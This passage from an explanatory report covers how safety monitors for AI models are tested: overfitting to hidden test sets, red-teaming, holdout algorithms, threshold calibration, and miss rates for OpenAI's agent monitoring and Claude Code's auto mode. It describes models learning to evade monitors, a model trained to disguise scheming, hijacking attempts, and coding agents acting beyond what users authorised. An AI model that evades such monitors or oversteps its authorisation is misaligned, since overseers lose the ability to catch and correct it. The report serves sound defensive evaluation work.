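Even so, the experiments show that leaving a monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it remains a good test. Monitors can share weaknesses, much as LLM judges share mistakes, and a model that learns to exploit one monitor may exploit another by accident. If an untouched monitor raises fewer alarms after training, the model may be behaving better or may have become harder to catch. To tell which, developers need to measure the monitor's miss rate and false positive rate again on fresh, reliably labeled outputs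 from the trained model. In the July experiments, evasion seemed to spread to untouched monitors more readily than degradation did. When a model has only evaded a monitor, setting a new threshold can restore much of the monitor's usefulness.

Monitors tended to degrade gradually, so checking with the untouched monitor several times during training gives developers a chance to stop a bad run early. But if they use that monitor to choose between runs, they are selecting for low scores on it too, and it gradually stops being an independent test.

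### New attacks and old habits

Red-teaming renews a test set because it produces attacks that did not exist when the developers tuned the monitor. Each round can also target the current version's mistakes, which a fixed set can't do. Once the developers retrain the monitor on those attacks, they need new ones to find out whether it has really improved.

The new attacks should preferably come from different people. Suppose a monitor misses 20% of one team's attacks. After its developers retrain it on that team's findings, it misses 2% of the team's next batch but 15% of another team's. Most of the apparent improvement then comes from learning the first team's habits, such as its favourite topics and phrasing. Cunningham and colleagues guarded against this by comparing their probes with other classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never entered the training data.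 They chose the weights for each combination of probe and classifier using this same test set, but equal weights did almost as well for the best combination, so the bias is probably small.

Developers are under particular pressure to tune on a single finding when it becomes public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of the company's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure applies only to the technique the developers were trying to block, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a different one.

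Anthropic also prepares for unknown attacks by blocking requests that are probably harmless, so that a small classifier error is less likely to let something dangerous through. This can seriously inconvenience users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026, after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, the company cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%.

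Training on one attacker's work can also help against others. Merkelbach and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade*, trained a language model to disguise scheming, then trained a monitor on the cases the monitor had missed. The monitor became substantially harder for six other language models to deceive and modestly better at detecting scheming in unfamiliar data. The researchers had built their attacker from only one of the six. All six had the same kind of task, disguising transcripts that the monitor had already flagged, so human attackers with other methods would be a harder test.

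## Do secret and rotating test sets prevent overfitting?

A secret test set stops developers from training on its cases, but it does not prevent every kind of overfitting. Suppose a company hides 1,000 dangerous transcripts from the people who tune its monitor and tells them only the catch rate of each version. They can't paste a missed transcript into the prompt, but they can submit fifty versions and keep the one with the highest catch rate, which may be partly luck. And if the same pipeline produced both the hidden and the training transcripts, a monitor that relies on a quirk of that pipeline, such as odd file names, will do well on both.

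Other safeguards deal with some of what secrecy leaves open:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping cases secret | Training on the cases or writing rules for them | Choosing versions by their scores |
| Limiting queries and feedback | Learning much about the cases from scores | Shortcuts that work on the whole source |
| Replacing old cases | Further gains from cases that have leaked or guided tuning | The same shortcuts, if new cases come from the old source |
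| Collecting cases from independent sources | Credit for shortcuts that work in only one dataset | Lucky selection, if developers reuse the cases |

None of the four corrects a label that differs from the real goal.

Fresh questions also don't prevent developers from selecting a model version that scored well by luck. On Chatbot Arena, users write their own prompts and vote between the answers of two anonymous models, so the questions keep changing. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest.

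### Limiting what the scores reveal

The simplest way to limit feedback is to answer only yes or no, for instance when asked whether a version catches at least 85% of the hidden cases. After twenty such answers about 1,000 cases, the description-length bound on the error of a final score is about 0.09, compared with 0.27 after twenty exact scores.

Rounding the scores gives limited protection. Blum and Hardt show that their coin-flip attack still works if the organiser rounds to increments smaller than 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases. For 1,000 cases, that is about 0.03. Two algorithms control the feedback more carefully.

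### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout, or the reusable holdout. The developers can use a training set however they like, but they can query the holdout set only through the algorithm. It has a tolerance T and a budget, which is the number of times it may reveal a holdout score. For each version of the monitor, it does the following:

1. Compute the version's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
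2. If the two scores differ by no more than T, adjusted by a little random noise, report the training score.
3. Otherwise, report the holdout score with noise added, and subtract 1 from the budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Here is an invented run with a tolerance of 0.04 and a budget of 2:

| Version | Training score | Holdout score | Tolerance after noise | Reported score | Budget left |
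|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.043 | 0.82 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.036 | 0.86 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.041 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.038 | 0.84 | 0 |

For versions 1 and 2, the developers learn only that the training score is roughly right. Version 3 has overfitted the training set, and they learn that it really scores about 0.85. The noise makes it hard to use small score differences to work out which holdout cases a version got right. After version 4, they need a new holdout set.

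Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on data with 10,000 random attributes and coin-flip labels. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training and holdout sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on an ordinary holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy was within about 0.04 of the truth. In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried real information, and the analyst still found a good classifier using the reusable holdout.

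The method guarantees that, with high probability, every reported score is within a chosen distance of the true value until the budget runs out, no matter how the developers choose their versions. The number of versions that can be tested grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided few of them overfit. The proof assumes that the holdout cases are independent draws from the distribution of interest and that the score is an average over cases, such as the catch rate at a fixed threshold. The approach extends to other measures that no single case can change much, but it may not cover a partial AUROC that depends on a handful of harmless transcripts.

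The proof also requires far more data than any monitor developer has. Its formulas call for about 14 million holdout cases to guarantee an error below 0.1 for 100 versions, with a budget of 10 and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say that these settings aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones with 10,000 cases. A company that did the same would be taking a sensible precaution, but the proof wouldn't guarantee that it worked.

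### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, keeps track only of the best score so far. It has a step size, and it treats each version as follows:

1. Compute the version's score on the hidden set.
2. If it beats the best reported score by more than the step size, report it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, repeat the best reported score.

With 1,000 hidden cases and a step of 0.02, a run might look like this:

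| Version | Hidden score | Score to beat | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.803 | none | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.812 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.786 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.847 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.853 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.869 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The developers never learn that version 2 caught nine more cases than version 1, so they can't build on a difference that may be luck. They will see at most about 50 new scores, however many versions they submit, because a score between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.02 only about 50 times.

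The Ladder's guarantee covers any number of adaptively chosen versions, again assuming independent cases from one distribution. Its worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of versions, whereas the error with exact scores can grow with the square root. But even with the best step size, the bound for 100 versions and 1,000 cases is about 0.33 at 95% confidence. It falls to about 0.07 with 100,000 cases.

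In practice the Ladder did much better than this. Under the coin-flip attack with 4,000 scored labels, its error stayed within the range expected by chance for random classifiers. When Blum and Hardt used it to recompute the rankings of Kaggle's photo-quality contest, only a few places in the top ten changed.

These tests used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step to one standard error of the difference between the new monitor and the previous best, measured case by case. If the two monitors disagree on 15% of the dangerous cases, the step is about 0.027 with 200 cases and 0.012 with 1,000. This is a lenient threshold, and Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) found a practical attack that badly biases the Ladder. Adding noise to the comparisons and the reported scores defeated the attack and improved the theoretical error rate.

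For a team choosing between monitor prompts, the Ladder is probably the easier of the two algorithms to adopt because it needs no budget. Either one fails if someone on the team reads the hidden cases.

### Hidden prompts in AILuminate

The best-documented hidden test sets are for general models, not monitors. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how chat systems respond to hazardous prompts in 12 categories. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 confidential ones in each language, and four ways to run the test:

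| Test | Prompts | What grades the responses | Can the developer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open-source model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open-source model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private evaluator | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | MLCommons' private evaluator | Yes |

Developers can repeat the practice test until they are satisfied and then take the official test. A system that has memorised the practice prompts should score noticeably lower on the official test than on the practice test. But MLCommons describes the online practice test as a very close approximation to the official one, and both use the same evaluator. If that evaluator wrongly accepts a certain kind of harmful answer, a developer can tune a system towards that mistake on the practice test and benefit from it on the official one.

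The hidden prompts also share the limits of the public ones. Contractors wrote the first version's prompts to a specification. MLCommons warns that its prompts are deliberately clear-cut and did not come from real users, and that a good result does not mean a model is safe.

MLCommons (2026) expects even this benchmark to become less useful over time and is building a system to replace its prompts. It cites BenchRisk, a framework that rated 26 AI benchmarks on how long they would stay useful. The median score was 5 out of 100, and AILuminate scored 75. The new system will retire a prompt when measurements show a problem, such as nearly every AI system passing it, rather than on a fixed date. It will then check whether the remaining prompts still cover every hazard and level of difficulty, and order new ones to fill any gaps.

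The measurements draw on item response theory, which the designers of the SAT and medical licensing exams also use. In a common version of the theory, the probability that a system passes a prompt is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is how sharply the prompt separates strong systems from weak ones. If b is far below every system's ability, they all pass and the prompt no longer helps to compare them. For a monitor, the equivalent would be an attack that every version catches.

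### Testing a model without revealing the questions

A hidden prompt stops being secret when an evaluator sends it to another company's model. Truong and colleagues compare this with the SAT, where test-takers forget most of the questions. A model provider, however, can log every prompt it receives, and the prompts may end up in later training data. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator has to trust the provider to follow it.

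In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of "double-blind" testing, in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, present it as a way to prevent contamination and to protect sensitive questions, such as those about cybersecurity. It works roughly as follows:

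1. One party rents a machine with a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts everything in memory so that even the cloud provider can't read it.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software that the enclave is running. Both parties compare it with the software they agreed on.
3. Google uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its prompts, both encrypted. Nothing runs until both parties approve the code.
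4. The enclave runs the prompts through the model, sends the results to whoever the parties agreed should have them, and shuts down.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The research institute AVERI used AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. According to earlier measurements, encryption adds less than 5% to the computing required. Legal agreements and code review took more effort.

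The protection was weaker than intended. Google could not easily rebuild the model from open-source parts, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could not inspect. An enclave also protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against them. Here Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its own service checked the signed fingerprint. AVERI therefore could not rule out by cryptography alone that Google saw the prompts, though these gaps don't suggest that it did.

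The pilot also provides no evidence about overfitting, because nobody published a score for Gemini. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI graded its own run and gave Google a confidential report. Such a report is also feedback, because if AVERI reused the prompts on a later model, Google's developers would already know something about how the previous model did.

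### Hidden tests built for monitors

The clearest example of a restricted test for monitors is PINT, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors from the security company Lakera. Lakera keeps the dataset off the public internet to protect it from overfitting, and researchers can ask for access. Lakera's webinar announcement, *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, also mentions a way to produce new versions if developers start to overfit the current one.

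But Lakera sells its own detector. Lakera states that no model, including its own, is directly trained on the data. The company could still compare versions of its detector by their PINT scores, which a competitor without access can't do. Anyone with access could also tune on the data, so how well secrecy protects against overfitting depends on whom Lakera gives access to.

The webinar announcement claims that developers have overfitted to every public prompt-injection benchmark so much that the scores are uninformative. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. The inflated scores that Fomin found on such benchmarks probably came from shortcuts, not from repeated use of the test sets.

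Independent tests avoid the conflict of interest, but their prompts may still be exposed. In BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues compared products from 17 providers, but some of their prompts were already public. AI companies can also keep private test sets for their own monitors. Anthropic, for example, tested one on exchanges from red-teamers kept out of the training data.

An enclave could in principle hold a monitor instead of a chatbot. Outside researchers could then run unpublished attacks against a company's monitor without showing the company the attacks or seeing how the monitor works. This would be most useful for attacks that are dangerous to publish.

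### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check hidden labels. If 5% of the transcripts labeled dangerous in a hidden set are really harmless, a perfect monitor will appear to miss 5%, and its developers can't see why. Truong and colleagues propose hiding a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring rule, but publishing what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

For a monitor's test set, this would mean publishing the definition of danger, how the organisers collected and labelled the transcripts, and how often human reviewers disagreed. An independent auditor could read a random sample of the hidden cases, and the organisers could publish retired cases. Hiding the scoring rule makes less sense for monitors, because developers need to know which false positive rate to aim for. A monitor tuned for 5% may do badly at 0.1%.

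When the test set is secret, developers also can't read their monitor's mistakes to see what to fix. They can keep a separate open set for this and add retired cases to it. As a compromise, they can be given a catch rate for each type of attack, which shows where the monitor is weak without revealing any transcripts. But these rates reveal more than a single overall score would, and each is based on fewer cases.

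A prompted monitor that runs on another company's language model is fully exposed to the logging problem, because that company receives every test transcript. The monitor's developers could get the company to agree not to store the transcripts. They could also test on an open model that they run themselves, but the results might not hold for the model they actually use.

Some researchers would rather publish everything and keep adding new cases, because secrecy favours whoever has access. Truong and colleagues give the example of Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and also sells training data, so its customers' training data may resemble its tests. Others think that secrecy matters more than letting outsiders reproduce results. Monitor test cases have a further reason to stay private, because a published list of attacks that a monitor misses would help attackers.

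### Replacing cases without losing the comparison

Rotation can change a score even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose a monitor catches 160 of 200 dangerous cases, or 80%. The organisers retire 50 cases that every monitor catches and add 50 new ones, of which this monitor catches 40. It now catches 150 of 200, or 75%.

After the test set changes, a developer who still has the old monitor can compare it with the current one by running both on the new set. Otherwise, the old and new sets need some cases in common. For example, the old monitor might have scored 80% on the old set and its successor 76% on the new one. If the successor scores 83% on the shared cases and the old monitor scored 78%, the new set is probably harder and the monitor has probably improved. However, developers have had the longest time to learn the shared cases. Replacing a quarter of the set at a time would make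 each set overlap with the previous one without keeping any case forever.

### How many fresh cases does a comparison need?

The largest cost of rotation is the supply of dangerous examples. To tell a monitor that catches a share p₁ of dangerous cases from one that catches p₂, a standard approximation for the number of examples needed per monitor is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

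The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good monitors. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For catch rates of 80% and 75%, the formula gives about 1,100 examples per monitor, or 2,200 in total if each monitor gets its own set.

Running both monitors on the same examples greatly reduces the number of examples needed, because only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison. Blum and Hardt use a paired comparison in the Ladder for this reason. The last column assumes that the monitors disagree on 15% of dangerous cases.

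| True catch rates | Separate examples, per monitor | Shared examples, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 115 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,100 | 470 |
| 80% and 78% | 6,500 | 2,900 |
| 80% and 79% | 25,600 | 11,800 |

A company that compares two prompts on a few hundred examples can detect only large differences, but most differences late in tuning are small. Keeping the examples secret doesn't make small differences easier to detect.

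The figures also assume that the examples are independent. Llewellyn and Gray point out in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* that test prompts often aren't. If a test set has ten variations of each scenario, and the results of any two variations of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the developers need 5.5 times as many examples, which raises the 1,100 to about 6,000, from 600 scenarios.

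In Storf and colleagues' sandbox experiments, about half of the agents given a secret harmful task failed to complete it, so collecting 1,100 usable transcripts would take more than 2,100 runs. A company that replaced a set of that size every three months would need over 8,000 runs a year. If it kept using the same sandboxes and the same models as saboteurs, each new set would still have the old set's shortcuts.

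## How are thresholds set and error rates checked once a monitor is in use?

Developers can overfit a threshold just as they can overfit a prompt. Suppose they try fifteen combinations of prompt and threshold, each of which would flag 1% of harmless transcripts in the long run, and keep the one that raises the fewest false alarms on 500 harmless transcripts. If the combinations make independent errors, the chosen one will flag only 1.6 of the 500 on average. Its false positive rate will appear to be about 0.3%, but in use it will raise about three times as many false alarms as the developers planned for.

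A smaller bias remains even if they have only one monitor. If they lower its threshold as far as they can without flagging more than 5 of the 500 transcripts, it flags 1% of those transcripts but, on average, 1.2% of new ones. To set a threshold properly, they need to correct for this bias and use a calibration set, meaning labelled cases that they have not used to train or choose the monitor.

### Conformal risk control

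Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps an error rate within a target. For false alarms, developers run the monitor on n harmless calibration cases and choose the lowest threshold at which

n/(n + 1) × observed false positive rate + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target

With 500 cases and a target of 1%, the monitor may raise at most four false alarms, because four make the left side of the inequality 0.998% and five make it 1.2%.

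The formula follows from ranking the 500 calibration cases and one new harmless case by suspicion score. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 501 places. The threshold is the fifth-highest calibration score, so the monitor flags the new case only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/501.

This guarantee holds on average over both the new case and the calibration set that the developers happened to draw, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. For a particular calibration set, the true rate can be higher. With 4 of 500 cases flagged, the true rate exceeds 1% for about 44% of possible calibration sets and 2% for about 3% of them. Developers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1% could allow at most one false alarm among the 500.

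Low targets need many harmless cases, even if the monitor flags none of them:

| Target false positive rate | Fewest cases, guarantee on average | Fewest cases, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

Minimum sample sizes like those in the last column predate language models. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies how to turn probe scores into alarms for AI agents, attributes them to Neyman–Pearson classification, a branch of statistics.

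The method also only works if the error moves in one direction as the threshold rises. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this condition the error can exceed its target by an arbitrary amount. False alarms meet the condition because a higher threshold never produces more of them. The share of alarms that are real does not, because raising the threshold might remove a real alarm and leave the false ones. A company therefore can't use the basic method to promise its reviewers that half of all alarms will be real.

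The most important assumption is that new cases and calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change any probabilities. Suppose a company calibrates its monitor to a 1% false positive rate on chat transcripts. Coding agents then grow to a fifth of its traffic, and the monitor flags 6% of their harmless transcripts. The overall false positive rate doubles to 2%, and the formula does not detect the change. Even if the traffic never changes, the guarantee covers only the overall average. An overall rate of 1% could be 0.5% on nine-tenths of the traffic and 5.5% on the rest.

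### Alarms while a model is still writing

Many monitors check a transcript repeatedly as it grows. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, it will flag 39% of harmless transcripts with 50 steps. Developers should therefore set the threshold using whole transcripts, and count a harmless transcript as a false alarm if any step crosses the threshold.

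*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests both the version of this approach that controls the average rate and the stricter one that controls the rate with high probability. It compares them with two versions of a more elaborate monitor, the e-valuator, which trains a separate classifier for each step to estimate how many times more likely the scores so far would be if the output were unsafe than if it were safe. The basic version raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1 divided by the target, so a 5% target requires a ratio of 20. The other version learns a less cautious cut-off from extra calibration data.

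The first test was to catch wrong answers that two models gave to maths problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and a small Mistral model solved 26%. A separate model scored each step of their working. The other tests used two collections of harmful conversations: Anthropic's red-teaming data, scored by Llama Guard, and FineHarm, scored by a small model that its developers had trained for that dataset.

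False alarms stayed within the target in every case except the basic e-valuator on the Mistral model's answers, where they exceeded targets of 5% and 10%. The better e-valuator caught the most problems on the red-teaming data, but the simple thresholds caught the most on FineHarm. The simple thresholds also raised alarms earlier, about halfway through a wrong maths solution.

The scores fed into the monitor mattered more than the method for setting the threshold. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful cases on FineHarm, but less than 80% on the red-teaming data. In another experiment, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate scoring model for maths with the Mistral model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation. At a target of about 30%, the share of wrong answers caught fell from over 90% to about 50%. Every target in that experiment was 5% or higher, far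 above what a company could tolerate on millions of transcripts.

The same method can limit misses instead. With 200 dangerous calibration cases and a target miss rate of 5%, the monitor may miss at most 9 of them. In the maths test, the method kept misses within the target, but low targets led to many false alarms. A single threshold can't guarantee both error rates. The exchangeability assumption is also harder to defend for misses, because attackers look for cases that the monitor handles badly.

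Some methods avoid the assumption by adjusting as results come in. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses one called conformal decision theory, which controls the long-run error rate whatever the distribution of cases. But these methods need feedback on their errors. Reviewers can report a false alarm because they have read the transcript, but usually nobody knows about a miss.

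### Why misses are hard to find

When dangerous transcripts are rare, a monitor's false positive rate is easy to measure in live traffic. If one transcript in 100,000 is dangerous and the monitor flags 1% of all transcripts, nearly every alarm is false, so the share flagged is almost exactly the false positive rate. A company can track this share daily without labelling anything, and a sudden rise suggests that the traffic has changed.

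Reviewing only the flagged transcripts can't reveal the dangerous ones the monitor missed. If 1 in 100,000 transcripts is dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 will contain 0.1 dangerous ones on average, and about 90% of such samples will contain none. Finding none in 10,000 shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 transcripts are dangerous, and that limit is 30 times the true rate.

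A more efficient audit concentrates on suspicious transcripts that fell short of the threshold. Reviewers read each unflagged transcript with a known probability q, which is higher for higher scores, and count each dangerous one they find as 1/q missed cases. This invented audit covers 10 million transcripts, of which 100 are dangerous:

| Suspicion score | Transcripts | Dangerous | Transcripts read | Dangerous ones found, on average |
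|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 80 | 10,000 | 80 |
| Just below the threshold | 90,000 | 15 | 9,000 | 1.5 |
| Low | 9,900,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |

Each dangerous transcript found just below the threshold counts as 10, so on average the audit correctly estimates 15 misses there. The estimate is rough because reviewers will usually find between zero and three. They will almost never find one of the five dangerous transcripts with low scores, and if they did, it would count as 9,900 misses. Those five matter a great deal if a shortcut gives every attack of a certain kind a low score. Choosing transcripts by the scores of a very different monitor could help find them, unless the two monitors share the weakness.

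A company can also plant dangerous transcripts in the live traffic and count how many the monitor catches. This tests the whole system, including whether a reviewer acts on the alarm, and the company can make as many cases as it wants. If a monitor catches 90% of 200 planted cases, the margin of error is about four percentage points, but that margin accounts only for chance. Planted cases include only the kinds of danger that somebody thought of, and they may be more obvious than real ones. Developers who tune the monitor on planted cases will also need new ones to test it.

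### What OpenAI has published

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its staff use. According to IT Brief UK, the system had covered tens of millions of agent transcripts in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of which came from red-teaming. No real conversation triggered the highest level, meant for serious misconduct such as coherent scheming.

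OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, along with others that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the miss rate, because employees report what they notice, and cases that are obvious to them are probably easier for a monitor to catch too. The number of reports also matters. If there were 20, a monitor that misses 14% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of catching them all.

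By October 2026, OpenAI had a longer chain of checks. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews transcripts, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. The company tests this system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents are real, but they include only misconduct that was detected. Simulated attacks can include kinds of misconduct that have never been detected, and audits use the traffic that the monitor handles in practice.

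### Error rates for Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published more detailed figures for auto mode in its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier blocks dangerous actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each action. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning reviews whatever the first one flags.

| Test cases | Number | Result | Separate from tuning? |
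|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary actions | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked | Not stated |
| Real cases of the agent overstepping | 52 | 17% missed | No |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed | Not stated |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% missed | Not stated |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after fixes | Not stated | 7% missed | Partly |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. But there were only 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or something flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any that went unnoticed. The developers also used these cases to tune the first check and to help decide which parts of the transcript the classifier should read.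 For both reasons, the 17% may be somewhat too low.

The second check reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised misses on the 52 cases from 6.6% to 17%. (Since 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The 0.4% is a rate per action, so a session with 100 actions would have about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent. To limit the disruption, Anthropic has the agent look for a safer route after a block, and auto mode hands control back to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

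*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* (besthub.dev) reports much worse figures from an outside stress test, with a miss rate of 81.0% and a false positive rate of 19.8% over 253 actions. The test used 128 scenarios based on four common maintenance tasks, such as deleting old code branches, and varied how vague the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Scenarios designed to be ambiguous should produce more errors than everyday work, and an LLM judge supplied the labels, supplemented by human checks.

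Part of the difference arises because auto mode lets some actions through without consulting the classifier, including edits to files within the project. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, and besthub.dev gives a miss rate of 70.3% for those. The published counts imply that 51 of the 115 misses were actions that never reached the classifier, so tuning it or lowering its threshold would not have caught them.

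*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported an experiment with planted cases. During a coding study, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The 1,053 testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Because the commands were meant to be obvious, auto mode probably misses more than 11% of subtler mistakes.

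This experiment also shows why employees' reports are a poor way to estimate a monitor's miss rate. Auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers refused, a miss rate of 4%, but it missed 12% of the 910 commands that they approved. Anyone who checked it only against what people noticed would have underestimated its overall miss rate by a factor of nearly three.

Apollo Research tested Anthropic's classifier partly on attacks that hadn't been used to tune it. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the system it was protecting. On a second set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. This is better evidence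 of real improvement than the fall in the overall miss rate from 12% to 7%, which includes the attacks that Anthropic had seen. Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

In another outside test, testers tried 720 times to hijack each of three Claude models with hidden instructions, and no attempt succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any safeguards, so the monitor had almost nothing to catch.

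Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison depends on how often the systems flag each kind. If they flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, auto mode would be slightly worse, with 72 harmful sessions among those flagged compared with 63 for manual approval.
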